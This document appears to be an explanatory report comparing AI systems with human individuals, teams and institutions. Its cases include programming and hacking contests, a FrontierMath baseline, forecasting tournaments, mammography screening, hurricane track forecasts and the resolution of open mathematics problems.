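AI also finished first against a larger field that summer. In the International Olympiad in Informatics, secondary-school students compete individually at programming. Nearly 400 took part in August 2026, and the best scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 during the contest, under the same limits as the students on time, internet access and submissions. Its developers had trained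 the underlying model on competitive programming and designed the rest of the system for this contest. A year earlier, OpenAI's system had ranked sixth against 330 students.

One win is weak evidence that an AI would keep finishing first. In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest with 804 human entrants. It called two commercial models 4,773 times, at a total cost of about $1,300. But the agent's rating, which also reflects its earlier contests, was equal to 66th place among AtCoder's active users. Some of those earlier results probably came from weaker versions, so the winning agent may have been better than 66th.

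### Three students and one computer

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) has a field of three-student teams, each sharing one computer for five hours, according to Arizona State University. In 2025, 139 teams reached the world finals, and the best solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. An official ICPC judge marked the system's answers in parallel with the students'.

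*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini solved ten problems, eight of them in the first 45 minutes, and would have come second among the university teams. The organisers confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

GPT-5 and an experimental OpenAI model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model, rather than OpenAI's staff, chose which to submit. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model's first choice was right for 11 problems and that it solved the remaining one on the ninth submission. The models could run and test their code but had no internet access.

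Everyone had the same deadline but worked under different conditions. The three students on a human team shared one keyboard, so they had to take turns typing. Lin and Cheng describe several Gemini agents that each proposed solutions, ran tests and then built on all the attempts so far. Gemini was therefore closer to a team than to one contestant, but its agents did not have to share a computer.

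No university team solved problem C, which was about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. The best team solved the other 11 problems, so the pooled score of all 139 teams was also 11. As in the AtCoder algorithm final, the other human entrants solved nothing that the strongest one missed. By contrast, the ten security professionals on the university network mostly found different weaknesses from one another. In a contest with a few very hard problems, pooling may add little to the best entrant's score.

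Gemini solved problem C but missed two others that the best human team solved, so together they would have solved all 12. OpenAI's system solved all 12 on its own. No later finals have taken place, because ICPC has scheduled the "2026" finals for April 2027 in Dubai.

### Hacking contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven hacking contests in the first half of 2025, with very uneven results.

| Contest | Field | Claude's result |
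|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF (aimed at high-school students) | 10,460 teams | 297th, 32 of 41 tasks |
| AI vs Humans | 161 teams | 30th, 19 of 20 tasks |
| Airbnb (technology companies, by invitation) | About 180 teams | 39th, 15 of 30 tasks |
| PlaidCTF (expert level) | Open field | No tasks solved |
| DEF CON qualifier (expert level) | Open field | No tasks solved |
| Student network defence, qualifier | 28 teams | 10th |
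| Student network defence, regional | 9 teams | 6th |

The same model, or close relatives of it, could thus place in the top 3% of one field and solve nothing in another within a month. Rank and score can also give different impressions of performance. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of the teams, so it tied with the median team.

Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the student teams in the first defence contest, and in the second Claude did not have to protect physical devices such as security cameras. But one server showed an aquarium animation to anyone who logged on. Its text pictures of fish filled Claude's context window, and after each automatic summary Claude forgot that it had been trying to log on.

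The amount of human steering varied. In AI vs Humans, the researcher responsible for Claude started it 32 minutes late and left it to work alone. During part of PicoCTF, a researcher typed information about the tasks into a chat window and discussed them with Claude. Claude made its slowest progress during this period and did much better when it had direct access to a computer equipped for security work.

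Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, organised the AI vs Humans contest, with 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering over 48 hours. *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, an article in The Decoder, reports that four AI teams solved 19 of the tasks. No AI team solved the remaining task, but about 14% of human teams did. The article places the best AI team in the top 5%. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have been the best AI team if it had started on time, but would have come 22nd of 161, which is in the top 14%. The 5% figure may count teams that registered but never took part.

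Palisade's AI entrants did worse in a larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse 2025. The best solved 20 of 62 tasks and came 859th, which was in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones, according to The Decoder. Many tasks required connecting to another machine, which most of the agents had no good way to do. Such results also depend on how much work people do before the contest. One developer had spent about 500 hours building an agent, and another had spent 17 hours adapting existing ones.

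### Who was on NeuroGrid's AI teams?

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, which gave human-only teams and AI teams the same 36 challenges and 72 hours to solve them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Together, the AI teams solved 33 challenges, only one more than the best AI team solved alone.

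During the contest, people oversaw the agents on the AI teams, which Hack The Box calls "AI-augmented". The AI side's score of 32 is therefore a score for people and AI together, and an agent working alone might have solved fewer challenges. The human-only side also had an advantage in the 36–32 result because it had more teams, 958 to 120. If both groups' scores had the same average and followed the same bell curve, the best of 958 teams would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 120 about 2.6.

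Across all teams, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but many human teams barely competed, and only 46% solved anything, compared with 73% of AI teams. If the solve rate is an average over all teams, the ratio falls to about 2 among those that solved at least one challenge. Among the top 5%, the ratio was 1.69, though this compares only about six AI teams with 48 human ones.

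A Hack The Box press release gives solve rates of 27% for AI-augmented teams and 16% for top human-only teams, the same ratio of 1.69. If these are shares of the 36 challenges, the top human-only teams solved about six on average, while the winner solved all 36. An AI team that solved 32 would then be far above almost every strong human team but still below the winner.

### Quick solves and full coverage

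At the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 tasks in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. The longer a contest runs, the more an entrant's rank depends on how many tasks it can solve rather than how fast it solves them.

A simple model shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose an entrant's total after t hours is:

tasks solved = K × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

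K is the number of tasks a competitor would eventually solve, and τ is the time it takes to solve 63% of them. Suppose an AI has a K of 15 and a τ of half an hour, and a human team has a K of 24 and a τ of 12 hours. After one hour, the AI has solved 13 tasks and the team has solved two. The team overtakes the AI after just under 12 hours. The AI would therefore win an eight-hour contest easily but lose a two-day contest by about nine tasks, although neither side's ability has changed. The experts in RE-Bench overtook the agents in much the same way.

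Comparisons of speed also depend on which tasks they include. An entrant that solves only the easy tasks will have a short average solve time. This may partly explain an odd result from NeuroGrid, where AI teams were slightly slower than human-only teams on average, but the best AI teams were three to four times as fast as the best human-only teams. The typical AI team solved more challenges, probably including harder ones that raised its average time. Comparing times only on challenges that both sides solved would remove much of this effect.

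Extra hours no longer favour people as reliably as they did in 2025. Two hours into the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later. According to The Decoder, Psyho thought AI was past the stage where it either found a solution quickly or was completely helpless. In the heuristic contests, people overtook the AI in less than ten hours in 2025 but did not overtake it in two days in 2026.

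### When the human field uses AI

Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for companies' security teams, put AI and humans in the same category. Teams could include designated accounts for AI agents, and 54 teams did. These accounts appeared on 17 of the top 25 teams, but on 16 of the 75 teams ranked from 26th to 100th. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, and Hack The Box does not claim that agents caused their success.

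Agents held 93 accounts, or 2.7% of the total, and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that only 46 of the 93 were active, so an agent account on a leading team does not prove that the agent contributed. The 4.2% could understate AI's role, since a person who found a flag with a chatbot's help would submit it from an ordinary account.

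The human reference had become stronger in the meantime. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026. The challenges and the entrants also changed, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to AI. An agent that tied for first place would have matched two teams in 2024 but 15 in 2026, many of which may have used agents themselves.

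When Sakana AI's agent won an AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people, the rules already allowed those people to use AI. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that the old rules let competitors use AI for ideas and code, and banned only automated cycles in which AI repeatedly improved a solution based on its scores. Sakana AI's agent had special permission to run such cycles.

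In August 2026 AtCoder banned most generative AI from its short heuristic contests, with exceptions for translation and some code completion. It was concerned that competitors' own reasoning was coming to matter less and that those who paid for better models could gain an advantage. For long contests it plans a "Human Only" division and a "With AI" division. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed allowance for each competitor, which would make spending more equal.

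A human-only division is the better reference for what people can do unaided, provided that organisers can enforce the ban on AI help. Enforcement is much easier in a hall in Tokyo than in an online contest with hundreds of entrants at home. But the few people who reach a supervised final are exceptionally good, so the human fields most reliably free of AI help may also be the least typical.

For an employer deciding whether an agent can work alone, teams of people with AI are usually the better reference, because the alternative to the agent is a professional with similar tools, which few employers would take away. But such teams make AI progress hard to measure because they also improve as models do. If every competitor uses the latest model, an agent built on that model could improve greatly from one year to the next without ranking any higher.

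A contest could address both uses by giving the same tasks to people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, with a fixed computing budget for the last two. Assigning competitors at random to work with or without AI would separate the effect of AI from the skill of those who choose to use it. NeuroGrid had the first two groups but did not assign teams to them at random, and it had no category for agents without human oversight. Its agents ran on models from a year ago, so people may have less to add to a hacking agent now.

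## Does the verdict change when a team replaces the individual?

Switching to a stronger human reference reverses the verdict on an AI system when the system scores above the weaker reference but below the stronger one. How long the reversal lasts depends on how far apart the two references are and how fast AI is improving. AI systems have been compared with more than one human reference in mathematics, forecasting and breast screening.

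### Eight teams and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions, from upper-undergraduate problems to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In spring 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to get a human baseline. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask outsiders for help. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on the benchmark, attempted the same questions.

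| Reference or model | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Top of the teams' usual range | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams, pooled | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team, lost to the strongest, and fell well short of the pooled score. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, so Epoch AI reasonably treats the two as roughly equal.

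Epoch AI wanted every team to include specialists in all four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), but no team did. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it makes up for the missing specialists, but it also gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI therefore thought a fair human score on these questions was about 20–30%, between the average and the pooled score.

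Epoch AI also chose problems that suited the participants' knowledge, which helped the teams. It did so because it wanted to compare reasoning, and the models' mathematical knowledge already exceeded any participant's. The scoring, however, may have hurt the teams. Each of the 16 advanced problems was worth two points and each of the seven general ones was worth one, with a bonus point for every subject in which a team solved at least one problem. A team that wanted the $1,000 first prize had reason to spend time on hard problems, but the baseline counts all problems equally.

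Teams also had little time. Each had about 20 person-hours, or 53 minutes per problem if its members worked separately. Survey respondents spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. More time would probably have raised the human scores.

The competition had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same correction gave o4-mini 37%, almost twice the 19% it scored on the full benchmark. If the correction inflates human scores as much, the true figures would be closer to 15% and 27%. Epoch AI's preferred baseline of 30–50% may therefore be too high.

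Models have since passed all these figures. Epoch AI expected them to exceed the 30–50% range by the end of 2025, which may have been slightly too early. LLM Stats' *FrontierMath*, a leaderboard of only 14 models, lists a score of 47.6% for GPT-5.4, which was released in early 2026. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at 94% by September 2026.

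The rise from 19% to 94% took about 16 months, or about 4.7 percentage points a month. At that pace, a model would need three and a half months to go from the average team's 19% to the pooled 35%. Who was ahead in spring 2025 depended on which of these references was used, but using the higher one could have delayed the claim that AI had overtaken people by only a few months.

### First in an open field

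Metaculus is a website where people and AI programs estimate the probability of future events. Its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, ranks entrants individually. An AI won the Cup for the first time in summer 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Another AI came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

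Bots rose quickly in the rankings. The best one came 25th in the Cup that ended in June 2025. In the next Cup, a bot from the company Mantic came eighth out of 549, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In spring 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

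Ben Wilson, who compares people and bots for Metaculus, urged caution about Mantic's eighth place because the contest had only 60 questions and most entrants were amateurs. Many entrants also skip most of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, in the bottom half.

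First place is harder to dismiss, since the winner also beat all the regular competitors, but luck still plays a large part with so few questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, so he had no commercial reason to play the results down.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison in a separate series, FutureEval, described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters, or Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros had not been given. This kept a bot from getting onto the team through lucky guesses on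 the 99 questions used to compare the bots with the Pros.

The "teams" are statistical. Metaculus combines the ten members' forecasts in one of three ways:

- For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median probability.
- For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.
- For a number, such as a share price, it averages the members' probability distributions.

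A head-to-head score then compares the two teams. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it is:

score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros)

Here p_bots and p_pros are the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the Pros gave the winner of an election an 80% chance and the bots gave a 70% chance, the bots score −13.4. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table converts each season's average score into the typical gap between the two teams' probabilities, but this gap is only a rough guide for numerical questions.

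| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros' lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Metaculus had warned in the spring that a result like this does not prove a tie. The 95% interval that season ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have been almost five points better or the bots more than two. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The series has no score between mid-2025 and spring 2026, so it cannot show whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

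Replacing individuals with teams improved the bots' standing against the Pros. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and Wilson reports that four of the ten still did in summer. Combining forecasts may have helped the bots more than the Pros. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2, although differences of that size could be chance. Adding weaker bots lowered the score, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

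In the same summer, a bot won an open contest with hundreds of entrants, mostly amateurs, while four of ten carefully chosen professional forecasters, hired for the comparison, outscored every bot on another set of questions. The entrants and questions differed, so the two results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that the forecasters' skill matters more here than whether they are counted as individuals or as a team.

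### One system against a crowd's median

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters had 0.081. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better.

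By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. These questions often call for judgement about one-off events.

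The human reference here is the superforecasters' median forecast. A reader of the 2025 results objected that comparing one model with a crowd's median was unfair to the model, since the median usually beats the crowd's typical member. This objection was fair for GPT-4.5 but matters less for Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning.

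The age of the human forecasts is a more serious problem. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare these with AI forecasts of later events. It accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity and expects the new round to repeat the flaw. The company sells superforecasters' work and says AI has not equalled them for its clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as reporting that Pros led in every season "by a large margin". That was reasonable for most seasons up to mid-2025, but not for either season in 2026.

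A market price pools the views of everyone who trades, and it may be harder to beat than either side. *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for its market questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. If superforecasters and AI systems both stay close to the price, their scores will be similar regardless of their skill.

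### A prediction about trained people in teams

These results bear on a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay arguing that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They reasoned that chance limits the accuracy of any forecast and that trained people are already close to that limit.

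The prediction has held so far. The bot team has not beaten the Pro team in any of the six seasons, and the spring interval makes a bot lead of more than about 2.4 points unlikely at that time. A meaningful lead, such as ten points, would have been obvious from 99 questions. However, the bots were losing by nearly 20 points when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025. The bots' scores should level off around zero if trained people are near the limit, and otherwise the bots should pull ahead. With results as variable as in spring, detecting a true lead of two points would take more than 300 questions, or about three seasons.

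FutureEval also only partly tests what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Its questions cover business, sport, technology and other subjects as well as geopolitics, and all of them resolve within a few months. Its human team is a median of ten forecasts, while a team that discusses a question might find evidence or mistakes that its members missed on their own. Nobody has yet reported a test of the best 2026 bots against trained teams that discuss geopolitical questions.

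Tools make the prediction harder to test. De Neufville notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. These forecasters improve as the models do, like entrants in hacking contests that allow AI, though a leading AI model is more than a simple automated tool.

The prediction covers how accurate forecasts are, but not how many can be made. De Neufville estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. For an organisation with hundreds of questions to update, an AI that is only as accurate as the Pros could be far more useful than they are. Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but has yet to be tested on conditional ones,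 such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash.

### A second reader

In breast screening in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads it. An AI that equals one good radiologist would therefore meet the usual standard in the United States but fall short of the stronger one in much of Europe.

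The *BMJ* review *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) included three large studies that compared 36 AI systems with the original radiologists' decisions on old mammograms. Two of the systems were more accurate than a single radiologist, but none was more accurate than the joint decision of two or more radiologists, so the verdict on those two systems reversed when a team replaced the individual.

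Five smaller studies all found AI more accurate than a single radiologist reading test sets in a laboratory. Almost half of the women in those test sets had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. Freeman and colleagues considered the studies to be at high risk of bias.

Those systems are now old. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared AI with both kinds of reading in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (2023). Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. Doctors confirmed 269 cancers, and the researchers counted how many each combination of readers had flagged.

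| Readers | Cancers flagged, out of 269 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, and the difference was within the margin the researchers had set in advance. It missed 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged, while the radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged. Because they missed different cancers, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI increased the number found. However, the AI worked alone only in the first reading, and radiologists made the final decision about every flagged mammogram.

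The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of using AI in practice, not whether AI could beat radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also see the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

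Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the group with AI support had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group with standard double reading, and needed 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily better for patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and may include tumours that the readers missed. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that removing many of the second readings did not cause more cancers to be missed.

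MASAI therefore compares a smaller human team using AI with a larger team working without it. Its result is a strong reason for a European clinic to adopt the smaller team with AI, but it isn't evidence that AI could replace both readers, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in both groups.

### Could anyone have used the pooled answer?

A pooling rule also determines whether the stronger reference describes something people could do in practice. Anyone can take the median of ten forecasts before the event, and clinics routinely send disagreements to a panel. By contrast, Epoch AI needed the answer key to give the eight mathematics teams their pooled score of 35%. Without it, teams with different answers to the same problem would have had to work out which was right. Forty mathematicians might manage that for many problems, but probably not for all.

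Such a score is still useful for checking whether AI can solve a problem that nobody in a group could. In the FrontierMath competition it could not, since each problem that o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team. Pooling can inflate AI scores too. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. The best system solved nine, but the five together solved all ten.

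## Has AI matched institutions at their own work?

Researchers and organisers assembled the teams in these comparisons for a study or a contest. An institution is too large to enter either, so evaluators compare AI with part of an institution's work, in one of three ways. An output test compares AI with what an organisation routinely produces, such as a weather agency's forecasts. In a record test, AI tries to solve problems that a whole field has worked on without success. In an opposition test, AI has to defeat an organisation, for example by breaking into a company's network.

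Success in one kind of test is weak evidence of success in the others. Breaching a bank's security, for example, does not show an ability to run a bank. All three kinds of test also tend to leave out much of an institution's work, such as setting aims, gathering data, taking responsibility for mistakes and acting on results.

### Where the hurricane will go

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the path and strength of tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific up to five days ahead, and updates its forecasts every six hours. After each season it publishes its own errors alongside those of the computer models its forecasters consult. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, including those for an AI model from Google DeepMind and the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts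 (ECMWF). Among individual models with three years of Atlantic forecasts, ECMWF's predicted storm tracks best.

The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles (1.85 km each), between a storm's forecast and actual positions. Within each ocean, all three sources forecast the same storms at the same times.

| Lead time | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: ECMWF | E. Pacific: NHC | E. Pacific: DeepMind | E. Pacific: ECMWF |
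|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 65.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 54.0 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 126.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 99.8 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

In the Atlantic, the AI's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's between one and three days ahead, and about the same at four and five days. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate for the first day and a half, but the AI's errors were 27% smaller at four days and 22% at five. The NHC's forecasts there set accuracy records that season at every lead time from one to five days.

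Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the NHC at the shorter Atlantic lead times, which sounds like less than 18%. They were comparing skill, which measures a forecast's error against that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a program that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and how past storms moved, without using the current weather around it. Its average error at three days was 293.5 nautical miles, so the official forecast had a skill of 72% and DeepMind's had 77%. Both descriptions are correct, but the difference in nautical miles matters more to people deciding whether to evacuate a town.

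ECMWF's track errors were larger than DeepMind's at every lead time, and more than 50% larger at three days. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because DeepMind's figure is the mean of many runs of its model, while ECMWF's comes from a single run. Averaging many runs of the US global model cut its three-day error in the Atlantic from 128.6 to 100.4 nautical miles, though it made almost no difference in the eastern Pacific. Storm tracks are also a very small part of what ECMWF forecasts, so these results don't show which of the two would better predict other weather, such as rain.

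The samples are effectively smaller than the number of forecasts, because forecasts of one storm made six hours apart share most of their errors. The 59 five-day forecasts for the Atlantic came from about a dozen storms at most. DeepMind's model was also not yet available for the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

A second season of results makes luck a less likely explanation. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, compared track errors up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model had smaller errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). These figures are preliminary and stop just before the Atlantic season's usual peak.

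The AI did less well at forecasting storms' wind speeds. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate at every lead time, with an average error at three days of 10.5 knots, compared with 12.9 for DeepMind. In the Atlantic, the two were roughly equal. AI has therefore overtaken a leading institution at one of its main products, but not clearly at another.

### What a good track forecast depends on

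Google does not fly aircraft into hurricanes. The NHC's track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because aircraft and other sources supply more data at those times. The data help forecasters directly and improve how the models represent the storm.

DeepMind's model was trained on historical storm records, and Google's engineers worked closely on it with scientists at the NHC and Colorado State University, according to Michigan Public (2025). Most AI weather models are also trained on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. If public agencies stopped measuring the weather, AI models would have no current conditions to start from and no new storms to train on. DeepMind's model has outdone the NHC only at the last stage of a long process, turning observations into a track.

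The NHC's forecasters also use AI. They first used AI models in real time in 2025, although output from some of the models often arrived too late. The official forecast may therefore already include some of the skill of DeepMind's model. In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat the usual ways of averaging the models at nearly every lead time, perhaps because forecasters gave DeepMind's model extra weight, but average errors can't confirm this. As with hackers and forecasters who use AI, the human reference increasingly includes AI's contribution.

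The centre does much that a comparison of tracks doesn't measure. It forecasts how far a storm's dangerous winds extend and how likely a patch of bad weather is to become a storm. It issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or flooding from the sea are expected, and warnings about 36 hours before. People use its forecasts to plan, so it also needs to avoid changing them too often. In 2023–25 its Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less from one update to the next than those of the five models tested, which did not include DeepMind's.

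Unlike Google, the NHC is also held to yearly accuracy targets, which the US government tracks under a 1993 law. In 2025 its two-day Atlantic track error was 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52, and its wind-speed error was 13.7 knots against a target of 10.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, illustrates how little the difference in accuracy may matter compared with these other duties. Four days before landfall, the NHC predicted that a major hurricane would cross the west of the island, and its track was off by only 11 nautical miles. In slides from NOAA, the US agency that runs the centre, DeepMind's tracks for Melissa are rated as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. Either forecast would have been good enough to plan an evacuation. But people must trust a forecast before they leave their homes, and the NHC has had decades to earn that trust.

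### Eleven tasks from a research group

Storm track forecasts are unusually easy to compare, because the storm's actual path is soon known. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested a wider range of work from a much smaller organisation, their own research group Epoch AI. They gave six AI models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to human work.

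Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the marking criteria. This doesn't mean they finished 65% of the jobs, because a chart with the right data and an unreadable legend might meet two-thirds of the criteria and still need a person to fix it. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the answer to whether AI can automate Epoch AI as "not yet".

DeepMind's model beat a national forecasting centre at one product, while the best general models fell short of a small research group across 11 tasks. The result may therefore depend more on how much of an institution's work is tested than on how formidable the institution is. Even the 11 tasks leave out a good deal of that work. Models had to find relevant background information themselves, and planning a project involves some choice of aims, but people had already decided which tasks were worth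 doing and would have had to correct any published mistakes.

### Problems that everyone had failed to solve

A famous open problem in mathematics provides a very strong human reference because it reflects the efforts of everyone who has worked on it, none of whom has solved it. An AI that solves one has therefore outperformed the whole field on that problem. Benchmarks of questions with known answers can't test for this.

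In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted how many of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers had been resolved by mathematicians and AI systems. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. That rate is more than 60 times the average for that period.

Ranking problems by mentions keeps anyone from choosing them according to what AI can solve. But it measures attention rather than difficulty or effort. A conjecture may appear in thousands of papers because other results depend on it, while only a few people try to prove it. If the ranking includes recent papers, a problem may also have risen into the top 100 because its solution made news. This could change a few places near the bottom of the list, but it could hardly account for 32 solutions.

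The count also pools results from every AI company and from people who worked with AI. A single system does much worse. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines an October release in which OpenAI reported progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. It reports that 63% of these results, about 234, were full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. Another 27% solved special cases. Ninety of the 372 results were on a list of 500 leading problems, which AI models had ranked. AI's success rate at open problems in 2026 was 6%, 18% or 32%, depending on the list and on who gets credit.

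Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each solution cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost about as much, OpenAI's whole run would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, which is probably less than many university mathematics departments spend in a year.

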